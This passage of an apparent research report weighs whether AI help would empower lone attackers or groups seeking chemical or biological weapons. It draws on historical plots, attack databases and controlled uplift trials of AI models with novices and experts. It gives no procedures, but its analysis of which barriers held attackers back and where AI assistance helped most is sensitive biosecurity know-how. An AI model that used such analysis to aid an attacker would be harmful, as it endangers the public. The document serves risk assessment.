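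The Rajneeshees' attack was easier than Aum's because they hoped only to make local people too ill to vote in a county election. An illness that rarely kills healthy adults was enough for that, although members had also looked into more lethal organisms. The group had the organisation, materials and skill for the attack it carried out, and the death toll was zero mainly because it wasn't trying to kill.

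AI advice could hardly have improved that attack. Such advice might have mattered if the same people had wanted to kill, because they already had a laboratory, some basic training and a group willing to commit crimes. They would have resembled the university-trained beginners whom some researchers expect to gain more from AI than complete novices, though this comparison is a guess about their skill.

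The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a lone expert rather than an organisation like Aum. In September and October that year, somebody posted anthrax to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at an army laboratory, had acted alone. Prosecutors argued that the anthrax came from a batch he maintained, that he was among very few researchers with the necessary skill, and that he had worked alone late at night just before each posting without a good explanation. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

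The science is also less certain than the prosecutors' conclusion. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (National Academies, 2011) reports that a committee reviewing the FBI's scientific work found genetic similarities consistent with the FBI's account, but that the data did not rule out other sources. The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. Investigators had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, but later cleared him. The physical evidence, the timing and Ivins's behaviour together make a fairly strong case against him, but conclusions about lone experts that rely on this case are uncertain too.

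If the Department of Justice is right, Ivins's job gave him almost everything that Aum had failed to assemble in five years: the organism, the equipment and two decades of practice. He would have needed only weeks and very little money. His purpose seems to have limited the deaths. The notes in the first letters told recipients to take penicillin, which would be odd advice from someone trying to kill as many people as possible. Prosecutors thought he wanted to rescue a failing vaccine programme, which was in fact revived after the attacks.

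AI would probably have added little to what Ivins could do with anthrax. His case also weakens Amodei's assumption that years of training screen out unstable people. Ivins had a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, but a mental health provider who had treated him described a history of homicidal threats and plans dating from his graduate studies, according to the Department of Justice.

### Kaczynski

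Ted Kaczynski worked alone and without a laboratory. He left a mathematics post at Berkeley in 1969 and from 1971 lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. He first killed someone with his eleventh bomb, more than seven years after the first. An earlier bomb, which he got aboard an airliner in 1979, could have caused mass casualties, but it produced smoke instead of a proper explosion and the plane landed safely.

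Kaczynski at first lacked hands-on knowledge, which he gained through years of practice. Later he lacked the will to kill in large numbers, since most of his targets were individuals he associated with modern technology. His technical mistakes did not end the campaign. The FBI caught him in 1996 after newspapers published his manifesto at his demand and his brother recognised the writing.

An AI tutor might have shortened Kaczynski's apprenticeship, although he bombed computer scientists and might well have refused to use one. Joy worried about what Kaczynski could have done as a molecular biologist. But as a biologist in his cabin, he would still have had no equipment and nowhere suitable to work. To get those things, he would probably have had to join an institution or find money and helpers, which would have ended the isolation that protected him for so long. He was more patient than almost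 anyone else on record, and that could have solved part of this problem. AI advice might therefore be most dangerous in the hands of someone with Kaczynski's temperament and Ivins's job, although that person would also need it least.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to cause mass casualties, and they had a safe base in Afghanistan. Ayman al-Zawahiri, its deputy leader and a surgeon, took charge of its biological weapons work in the late 1990s. Documents that journalists found on a computer in Kabul reportedly gave the project a start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of the 11 September attacks. Zawahiri first relied on a Pakistani microbiologist, but that arrangement didn't last. The 9/11 Commission (2004) reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a Californian university, then spent several months trying to grow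 anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar.

The American invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 ended al-Qaeda's weapons programme there. A US commission on intelligence failures concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than American agencies had believed, but no evidence has emerged that al-Qaeda had a usable weapon. The group lacked experienced people and ran out of time. Its leaders also seem to have had other priorities. *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), by the journalist Ron Suskind, reports that Zawahiri cancelled a planned gas attack on the New York subway in 2003, apparently because he wanted something bigger. If Suskind is right, a terrorist group may call off an attack for reasons other than restraint.

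An AI system could perhaps have given Sufaat some of the help that al-Qaeda sought from a more experienced scientist. This is the strongest argument that AI would have helped the group, because it had trouble recruiting and keeping experts. But AI couldn't have kept American forces out of Kandahar or persuaded the group's leaders to spend more.

In 2014 Islamic State captured Mosul, where many Iraqi scientists lived, and gained control of a large university, industrial sites and a great deal of money. Its staff included a man who had worked on Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons. It made crude chemical weapons and used them in Iraq and Syria. They injured many people but killed few, far fewer than its guns and bombs did. Coalition forces killed or captured some of its specialists, and by the end of 2017 it had lost nearly all its territory in Iraq.

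The Islamic State struggled mainly because it was running a weapons programme during a war and under airstrikes, and because its chemical weapons were usually less useful than the explosives it already had. A lack of information was a smaller problem. AI advice might have preserved some of the knowledge the group lost with its specialists, but it would have done little about the airstrikes or the weapons' poor results.

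Islamic State also tried coaching beginners from a distance, which is close to what people fear from AI. In 2017 a controller abroad exchanged messages with two brothers in Sydney, first about bombing an airliner and then about a device to release poison gas. The brothers abandoned the bombing at the airport. Australian police arrested them two weeks later and said they were still a long way from a working gas device. In Cologne the following year, by contrast, an Islamic State sympathiser managed to make ricin, a plant poison, in his flat. German police, acting on a tip from a foreign intelligence service, arrested him before he could attack anyone.

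The brothers' human coach could give only occasional instructions, while a chatbot would have been available at any time and might have known more. But Islamic State also sent them materials and pressed them to carry on, which a chatbot wouldn't necessarily do. Their failure is weak evidence that remote advice isn't enough, and the Cologne case is weak evidence that people may be able to make a simple poison without a coach. Ricin isn't contagious, so someone who makes it is still far from being able to cause mass casualties.

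### The dispute over hands-on knowledge

Some researchers treat these failures as evidence that a lack of written knowledge was never the main barrier. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons knowledge is held largely by teams, who pass it on by working together. Even state programmes with large staffs had trouble moving a process from one site to another. Secrecy makes this harder, because people who can't talk freely can't correct each other's mistakes. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson also stress hands-on knowledge in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014).

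This argument is usually given as a reason to doubt that novices could succeed, but it is also a reason to lower estimates of what groups can do. A group has more people than a loner, but it depends on their loyalty and has to deal with rivalries, fear of informers and members with doubts. Shortly before the Tokyo subway attack, another attempt by Aum to release botulinum toxin failed because a member chose to leave the toxin out.

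Secrecy can undo much of the advantage of size. In the earlier example of a plan needing five unrelated skills, a random group of 20 had about an even chance of covering them all. If secrecy restricts the work to five leaders, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. This invented example is harsher than Aum's situation, since Aum's leaders were better educated than random people, but the study by Danzig and colleagues describes the same trade-off between secrecy and skills. An AI system that was competent at even two or three of the skills could make up much of the loss without the leaders telling anyone else, so a secretive group may gain more from AI than its size and money suggest.

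*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, an earlier analysis, concludes more broadly that deadly bioterrorism may be far more difficult than people often claim, since a rich and motivated group failed at it. That seems right for the 1990s. But Aum is a poor test of the narrower claim that hands-on knowledge was the barrier. If the sect never had a dangerous strain, as Bleek suspects, it would have failed even with excellent laboratory skills. Its leaders also seem to have avoided ordinary suppliers partly because they feared that investigators would trace the purchase, a problem that a better-trained biologist might have faced too.

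Others think that cases from the 1980s and 1990s make the work look harder than it is now. Amodei argues this about materials, and Brent and McKelvey doubt that tacit knowledge is as big a barrier as others suppose. Aum did its biological work before most people had used the web, and its members couldn't ask an AI why an experiment had failed. Biologists can also now buy kits and services for tasks that once took weeks to learn.

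This argument is good for modern molecular biology, which Aum barely attempted. It is less convincing for growing bacteria, because textbooks had described the basic methods for decades before 1990. Aum could have read them, so more written information wouldn't have been enough. Interactive advice might have been, but the old cases can't settle that because nobody in them had it. Controlled trials can test it more directly.

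The years since Aum offer some evidence that technology had not already made such attacks easy. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that some public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with CBRN weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum was active, it hadn't happened. Either the work remained difficult or few capable people wanted to do it, and the absence of attacks doesn't show which. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because AI could greatly increase the number of capable people.

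Danzig was wary of taking comfort from failure. He compared groups like Aum to players of Russian roulette, who may pull the trigger many times before they reach a loaded chamber. Aum's history fits the comparison, since it failed with biological weapons for years and then killed people with sarin. But people remember Kaczynski and Aum because they persisted, while most plotters on record gave up, switched to something easier or got caught.

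### What the known cases leave out

Researchers can only study plots that somebody discovered, and discovery depends on factors that also affect success. Careless plotters are easier to catch, so the known cases probably understate attackers' competence. People who lost interest after a month leave little trace, so the same cases overstate attackers' persistence. Nobody can calculate how far these two biases offset each other.

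Some attacks have also nearly gone undetected. Health officials first attributed the Oregon outbreak to poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the real cause became known about a year later, after the guru publicly accused his own deputies. Japanese police collected samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's anthrax releases, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If those releases had caused a few scattered illnesses, doctors might have blamed something else.

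Even in the best-documented case, that of Aum, researchers disagree about why the group ended up with a harmless strain of anthrax. Bleek lists several possible explanations: a simple mistake, a deliberate trial run, or sabotage by a member. Danzig and colleagues suggest instead that members knew the strain was harmless and hoped to make it dangerous, which Bleek thinks was almost certainly beyond them. A chatbot might have caught a simple mistake or helped a little with an overambitious plan, but it would have made no difference to a trial run and couldn't have stopped a saboteur. Whether AI would have helped Aum therefore depends on why it had that strain in 1993, which interviews with the sect's members didn't settle.

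Another problem is that there have been too few attempts to estimate the chance of success precisely. Suppose researchers knew of 25 serious attempts to kill thousands of people with a biological or chemical weapon, all of which failed. If each had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, there would be a 47 per cent chance of all 25 failing. Even if each had an 11 per cent chance, all would fail about one time in twenty. Researchers could conclude from such a record that these attacks are not easy, but they couldn't tell whether the chance of success per attempt is one in a thousand or one in thirty.

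## What attack statistics show about individuals and groups

Databases of attacks cover hundreds of cases, so they can show whether individuals and groups differ in general. The main one for CBRN weapons is the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, compiles from public sources. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, most earlier discussion of the subject relied on theories drawn from a few high-profile events or on speculation based on attacks with other weapons.

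*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, nearly all with an ideological motive. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and some were plots that police stopped or the plotters gave up. About 77 per cent of all events involved chemicals and 22 per cent involved biological agents. Half of the biological events involved a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. At least 546 people died. Only 65 of the 284 attacks and attempts (23 per cent) are known to have killed anyone. The report gives this share as 31.3 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.

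Formal groups were behind 64 per cent of the events, individuals behind 14 per cent and small independent cells behind 8 per cent. The attackers in the rest are unknown. At least 43 per cent of the attacks took place during an insurgency. Of the three big surges, one came from Aum Shinrikyo, one from al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and one from Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. The figure for groups therefore partly reflects armed movements with territory, which most terrorist groups lack.

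### Obtaining a weapon

Righetti used the database to estimate how often people who wanted a CBRN weapon got one. He counted 263 successes in 581 attempts, or 45 per cent. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, and in 10 of the 48 in which they sought biological agents. By subtraction, groups, cells and unidentified attackers succeeded in 242 of 499 attempts.

| | Biological agents | Other agents | All |
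|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 10 of 48 (21%) | 11 of 34 (32%) | 21 of 82 (26%) |
| Everyone else | 16 of 82 (20%) | 226 of 417 (54%) | 242 of 499 (48%) |

Individuals succeeded much less often than groups overall, but with biological agents both succeeded about one time in five. The numbers are small enough to hide a real difference, since ten successes in 48 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 34 per cent. Still, the table contains no evidence that having an organisation helped people obtain biological agents, although it seems to have helped a lot with chemicals. This fits the case histories, in which secrecy and bad judgement deprived Aum of much of the advantage its size should have given it.

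Individuals also sought biological agents in 59 per cent of their attempts, compared with 16 per cent for everyone else. This explains only a little of their lower success rate. If they had chosen agents in the same proportions as everyone else, about 30 per cent would have obtained a weapon instead of 26 per cent.

These percentages are uncertain. Binder's report doesn't include the number of attempts that produced a weapon, and its 284 attacks outnumber Righetti's 263 successes. Both figures could be right if some attackers released something harmless, as Aum did with anthrax, but the definitions may also differ. Righetti thinks such databases probably overrepresent successes, because failures are harder to observe. He also cites an older count by W. Seth Carus, a specialist in the history of bioterrorism, in which eight of the 14 terrorists interested in biological weapons during the twentieth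 century (57 per cent) acquired one. That is nearly three times the rate in the START data, so the rate depends heavily on how serious an attempt must be before a researcher counts it. A "weapon" here may be a small amount of poison, so none of these figures is an estimate of anyone's chance of making a contagious pathogen.

### Deaths per attack

By the simplest comparison, groups are deadlier than lone attackers. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij found an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-wolf attack, against 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the countries he studied, according to War on the Rocks. Lawfare's *Wolves Who Are Lonely* attributes the difference partly to the division of labour, since a lone attacker has to choose the target, plan, get supplies and carry out the attack without help.

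Phillips (2015), in *Deadlier in the U.S.?*, compared attacks in 15 developed countries between 1970 and 2010. Attacks by organisations were generally far more lethal than attacks by lone wolves, but in the United States lone wolves tended to kill more people than groups did. Phillips attributes this to strong counterterrorism, which makes it hard for an organisation to prepare a large attack. If he is right, American lone wolves were deadlier because the police had weakened the groups, and any country that gets better at breaking up groups should expect a similar pattern.

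Access to guns could also explain some of the American result. Lawfare reports that lone attackers mostly choose guns while organisations mostly choose bombs, and guns are easier to get in the United States than in other rich countries. A lone American therefore has access to a very lethal weapon that takes little skill to use.

Many attackers also don't mean to kill anyone. Most terrorist attacks cause no deaths, and some movements deliberately avoid them, according to an LSE article on lone-actor lethality. Using the Global Terrorism Database, another START project, Righetti reports that 25 per cent of attacks in Europe were fatal but only 11 per cent in the United States. If many American groups attacked property, their low average death toll would be weak evidence of how many people they could have killed. Groups also differ enormously, as Phillips and Rethemeyer note in a paper on why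 some never kill and others do so consistently. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer had earlier found that larger groups, and those with territory and more allies, tended to be deadlier.

Averages are also a poor guide to the rare attacks that matter most here. In a dataset of 200 lone attacks with Spaaij's average of 0.62 deaths, adding one attack as deadly as Breivik's, which killed 77, would raise the average to 1.0. The 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, which happened after Phillips's data ended, killed 49 people, according to Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly?* Both attackers used conventional weapons, so neither needed the kind of expertise that AI might supply.

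Leaving out criminals removes some of the deadliest individuals from the CBRN figures. START keeps a separate database of people who used or sought these weapons, including those with purely criminal motives. Binder found 12 individuals in it whose plots each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and the others probably didn't. START has also begun to collect data on criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Individuals were responsible for 87 per cent of the first 71 events, which together injured at least 3,180 people and killed 64. Some attackers wanted to punish an employer or a business rival and didn't care what happened to the public.

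Lone people without advanced training have already killed dozens with chemicals or poisons, which data on ideological attacks alone would not suggest. These attackers were often insiders who could use materials or facilities at work, so they needed much less expertise.

### Leaks and arrests

Estimates of how many lone actors give themselves away range from 21 to 76 per cent, mostly because researchers count different things. Of three studies Righetti cites, one found that 21 per cent of attackers shared some details of the planned attack, and another that 26 per cent revealed specific intentions. The third, by Spaaij and the criminologist Mark Hamm, counted leakage of any kind and found it in 76 per cent of cases.

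People who leak their intentions aren't always caught, because a relative may not believe a threat or may not report it. Righetti treats the narrower kinds of leakage as a rough sign of poor security, and on that basis estimates that at most about three-quarters of lone actors could manage the practical side of a biological attack.

Arrest data suggest that working alone helps people avoid arrest. In American figures that Righetti takes from Smith and colleagues, an average of 1,900 days passed between a lone actor's first preparatory act and arrest, against 370 days for members of terrorist groups. About 80 per cent of lone actors stayed free for more than a year, compared with half of those in groups. A few extreme cases like Kaczynski's probably don't explain the lone actors' long average. If police arrested lone actors at a steady rate, an average of 1,900 days would leave 83 per cent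 of them free after one year, close to the 80 per cent in the data.

It is less clear what these people were doing for five years. The count starts at the first preparatory act, which might be something small, and Righetti notes that nobody knows how much illegal activity followed. He also estimates that few would-be bioterrorists would persevere for more than a year. Both can be true if most lone actors spend long periods doing very little. In that case, their patience limits them much more than the time they have before arrest.

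AI that speeds up a plan would therefore help groups mainly by reducing their risk of arrest, and lone actors mainly by making them less likely to give up. If it cut a project from a year to three months, and arrests came at a steady rate matching the one-year figures, a group's chance of avoiding arrest until the end would rise from 50 to 84 per cent. A lone actor's would rise only from 80 to 95 per cent, but by the same estimates of perseverance, four times as many lone actors would still be working at the end as in a year-long project.

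### Mental illness

People who fear that AI will empower a "deranged loner" assume that lone attackers are more often mentally ill and that illness makes them less capable. There is good evidence for the first assumption. Hamm and Spaaij found identifiable mental health problems in 40 per cent of 98 American lone attackers, against 1.5 per cent of the general population, according to Medical Xpress (2014). The 1.5 per cent must refer only to severe illness, because far more people than that have some mental disorder, so the real gap is smaller than it looks.

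Comparisons with group members avoid this problem. *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) compared 119 lone actors with a similar number of group members and found that the odds of mental illness were 13.49 times higher among the lone actors. Slides from the Australian National University overstate this as "13.5 times more likely". If a third of lone actors were ill, an odds ratio of 13.49 would mean that about 3.6 per cent of group members were, a ninefold difference. The same slides give smaller gaps from other studies, with mental illness in 22 per cent of lone actors against 8.1 per cent of group members and, among right-wing attackers, 40.4 against 7.6 per cent.

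Most of this research depends on what journalists and courts reported, and reporters may look harder for mental illness in someone who acted alone. In *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024) used better information, specialists' risk assessments of 143 convicted people. They also found significantly more mental health issues among lone actors and people who attacked in pairs than among group members. A Combating Terrorism Center review reports that rates of mental disorder fall as the number of co-offenders rises, but notes that some of the underlying samples are small.

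*Mental disorder in terrorism, mass murder and violence*, a report from the British security research centre CREST, says that mental disorders are rarer in terrorist groups than in the general population, probably because recruiters screen people out. It questions the common assumption that lone actors are simply people whom groups rejected. Any who were rejected, though, also missed out on the group's training. A chatbot might provide some of that training without screening them as a recruiter would.

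The evidence that mental illness makes attackers worse planners is much weaker. Corner and Gill found that lone actors with a mental illness were more likely than other lone actors to have a spouse or partner involved in a wider movement, to have recently suffered prejudice, and to be under stress or facing a life change. Poorer planning isn't among the main differences they report. The Australian National University's slides list equating mental disorder with irrationality and incapability as a mistake in discussions of the subject. Studies of known attackers miss anyone too unwell to get far, so they can't show that illness never interferes with planning, but they don't support treating a diagnosis as a safeguard. If the Department of Justice is right about Ivins, he carried out a technically demanding attack despite a long psychiatric history.

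Mental illness is therefore a poor predictor of which attackers would give up. Patience varies among mentally ill people as it does among everyone else, so a model that assumes mentally ill attackers will quit should be based on direct evidence of how persistent they are.

### Choice of weapon

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) used an earlier version of START's database to study individuals and small cells that sought CBRN weapons. It found that they largely matched their ambitions to their capabilities, and that their motives were narrower and more personal than those of larger organisations. Pinson told a research meeting that such actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", according to START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*.

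This is less reassuring about a future with AI assistance than about the past. If ambitious lone plots are rare partly because few people can carry them out, there could be more attempts as AI helps more people do so. If lone actors instead choose guns because they want a quick attack on people they hate, as Amodei suggests of many violent people, AI would change much less. Ackerman and Pinson's finding fits either explanation.

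Binder counts 32 CBRN plots known to have been abandoned, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. Those plotters evidently cared more about attacking somebody than about using a particular weapon. They are also the people most likely to respond to an obstacle, such as a chatbot's refusal, by choosing something easier. Binder observes that a government might therefore prefer not to push plotters away from a CBRN weapon if it thinks a CBRN plot is less likely to work and easier to detect than a conventional one.

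### Motive, ability and the missing plots

Amodei's claim that motive and ability rarely occur together holds up well as a description of frequency. Binder concludes that ideological attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and confined to criminals with inside access. When attackers did have both ability and motive, therefore, the ability usually came from their job and the motive was usually personal. These cases do not include the deadly chemical and poison attacks by untrained criminals, which took very little skill.

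The data are much less clear about whether the two are negatively correlated. START's database of individual attackers records the education of only 148 of its 541 people. Of those, 54 had some postgraduate education, or 36 per cent, far above the share in the general population and the opposite of what a negative correlation would predict. But newspapers are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of a diploma. If none of the other 393 people had any postgraduate education, the share would fall to 10 per cent, which is no higher than among adults in many rich countries. The true share could be anywhere between these two figures, and many of the degrees may have had nothing to do with weapons.

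Differences in what countries disclose also distort the figures. More than a third of the people in that database operated in the United States. Binder thinks this reflects the openness of American courts more than a higher number of attackers. Chinese authorities reported only 24 CBRN events in 35 years, and 22 of them came from a single group in 1998.

The most important gap in attack statistics is unrecorded plots. Righetti notes that databases like the Global Terrorism Database may omit plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned, and that American local police don't have to report every ideological crime they prevent. About eight American incidents involving the poison ricin have become public this century, roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public rate. Their estimate rests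 on private knowledge that outsiders can't check.

Failures missing from the data would make individuals look more successful than they are and hide how many people are trying. If individuals had made 30 times as many attempts as the 82 that Righetti counted, and all the missing ones had failed, the share who obtained a weapon would drop from 26 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But if AI then turned one failure in ten into a success, it would add about 240 weapons instead of six. One in ten is probably too high for the missing cases, since many of those people may have done little more than talk or make a few enquiries.

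## Controlled trials of who gains from AI help

Hardly anyone in the attack records had an AI system, so the records can't show how much further those people would have got with one. Controlled trials can measure how much AI helps volunteers with harmless or hypothetical tasks. A trial shows only how much its own participants gained, so it matters whether they were virologists, undergraduates or people who had never worked in a laboratory.

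### Teams, experts and students in 2024

In one of the first such trials, run by RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. According to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the plans were about equally viable. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 per cent of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and with so few teams the trial could have missed a fairly large effect.

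OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use the internet, and the other half could use both the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students.

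The experts gained two to three and a half times as much as the students, but none of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) points out that the experts used a research version of GPT-4 without the usual guardrails. The students used the ordinary version, so some of the experts' advantage may have come from the model.

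In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) noted that RAND had tested small groups and OpenAI had tested individuals, and suggested that both had overstated their findings. RAND concluded that language models did not raise the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, but it had only tested whether they helped people write a plan. Gupta and colleagues report that Anthropic also tested 30 experts in 2024 and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. All these models are far behind current ones, so the trials are now useful mainly as a baseline. OpenAI's also matters because it is a rare study that gave AI to both experts and beginners.

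### Novices in a laboratory

A good written plan is not much use to someone who can't carry it out, so in 2025 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small pilot of hands-on work. Ten employees who had never done laboratory biology attempted a common, safe three-day procedure with bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

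After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes in the other group, but its account of the second attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The most useful results are probably the observations of how people used the AI. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have. The o1 model did not make this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

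*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts that summer. The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biology or a related subject. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. Participants received no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders, neither of which had authority over the design.

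Three of the trial's five tasks made up the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed.

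Hong and colleagues then analysed all five tasks together and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group did slightly worse in the main result, but that figure measures something different, and neither is precise.

In the main result, four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished the core sequence. The interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6, which includes the later estimate of 1.42. The later estimate uses many more successes, because far more people passed single tasks than the core sequence. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The later estimate also accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability. The same statistical model puts the effect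 on the core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

If AI really made people 1.42 times as likely to finish the sequence, the success rate would rise from 6.6 to about 9.3 per cent, or roughly two extra people in a group of 77. With groups of this size, the AI group would still have fewer successes than the comparison group about one time in five. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

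The higher figure deserves some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished. The analysis gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all, so it may not have. It also suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to triple the success rate of novices like these on such tasks.

The gain on one task also can't be multiplied to get the gain on a long plan. If success at one task were independent of success at the others, three tasks with a 1.42-fold gain on each would give a 2.9-fold gain overall. The model's estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32-fold, and one likely reason is that the same able people pass every task. The earlier five-step example treated the steps as independent, so it probably exaggerates how quickly AI help would add up for a lone novice.

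### Hands-on skill or bad advice

The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, the task that seemed to need the most practice. Biologists usually learn it from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard. But 55 per cent of people without AI managed it, compared with 69 per cent of those with AI, who also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just misses statistical significance, but it is significant among people who attended nearly every session, at 62 per cent without AI and 80 per cent with it. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

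People in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI found the models less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

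The DNA task shows how much this mattered. Participants had to choose the right components and method before any bench work, and they could do this entirely on a computer. Sixty people with AI got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many of the 56 had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people started their last attempt with a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished.

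That is probably too optimistic, since people who choose the right design may also be better at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Their figures also cover only the AI group, so they indicate how much improving the advice might help, but not how much AI did help. Still, about half of the novices who started this task went into the laboratory with a plan that could not succeed, and they evidently couldn't tell. This gives figures for the problem Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raised, of users who can't recognise bad advice.

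It also means that the trial is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier than it first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Novices should benefit most from the improvement in handling bad questions, because they write the worst ones. But this is a prediction, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

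### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when the whole task is on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with AI could use several mid-2025 models, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and a little over 17 per cent with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

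One of the problem sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the SecureBio troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists. To get any of its 322 questions right, a person must pick out every correct statement in a list, so even experts score badly. Zhang and colleagues used the same format for a second test, on human pathogens.

| Average score | Novices with internet | Novices with AI | Experts with internet |
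|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |

The novices who took these tests had studied subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, and with AI they did better than the experts. On a third test, of molecular biology, the experts did better, by 33 per cent to 25. The comparison is weaker because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and some of the novices, though new to biology, had experience of testing language models.

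The novices also did not make use of much of the help. On most of the tests, the best model alone outscored the novices who were using AI, so they would often have done better by copying its answers than by trying to improve on them. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models alone score between 55 and 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the score of the novices with AI, though the novices had older models.

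Novices can do well on a test by copying because an expert has already worded the question correctly. In a laboratory, they have to notice and describe what has gone wrong themselves, and the Massachusetts trial suggests that many can't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Zhang and colleagues found no gain from AI on one long virology problem, where people with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent. The researchers had given participants the scientific paper behind the problem. They think participants therefore had to interpret a source but not find one, and that AI may help most with finding sources. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task, so the result is only weak evidence for this explanation. If the explanation is right,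 AI adds less for a trained person who already knows which paper to read.

### Plans written by people with a little training

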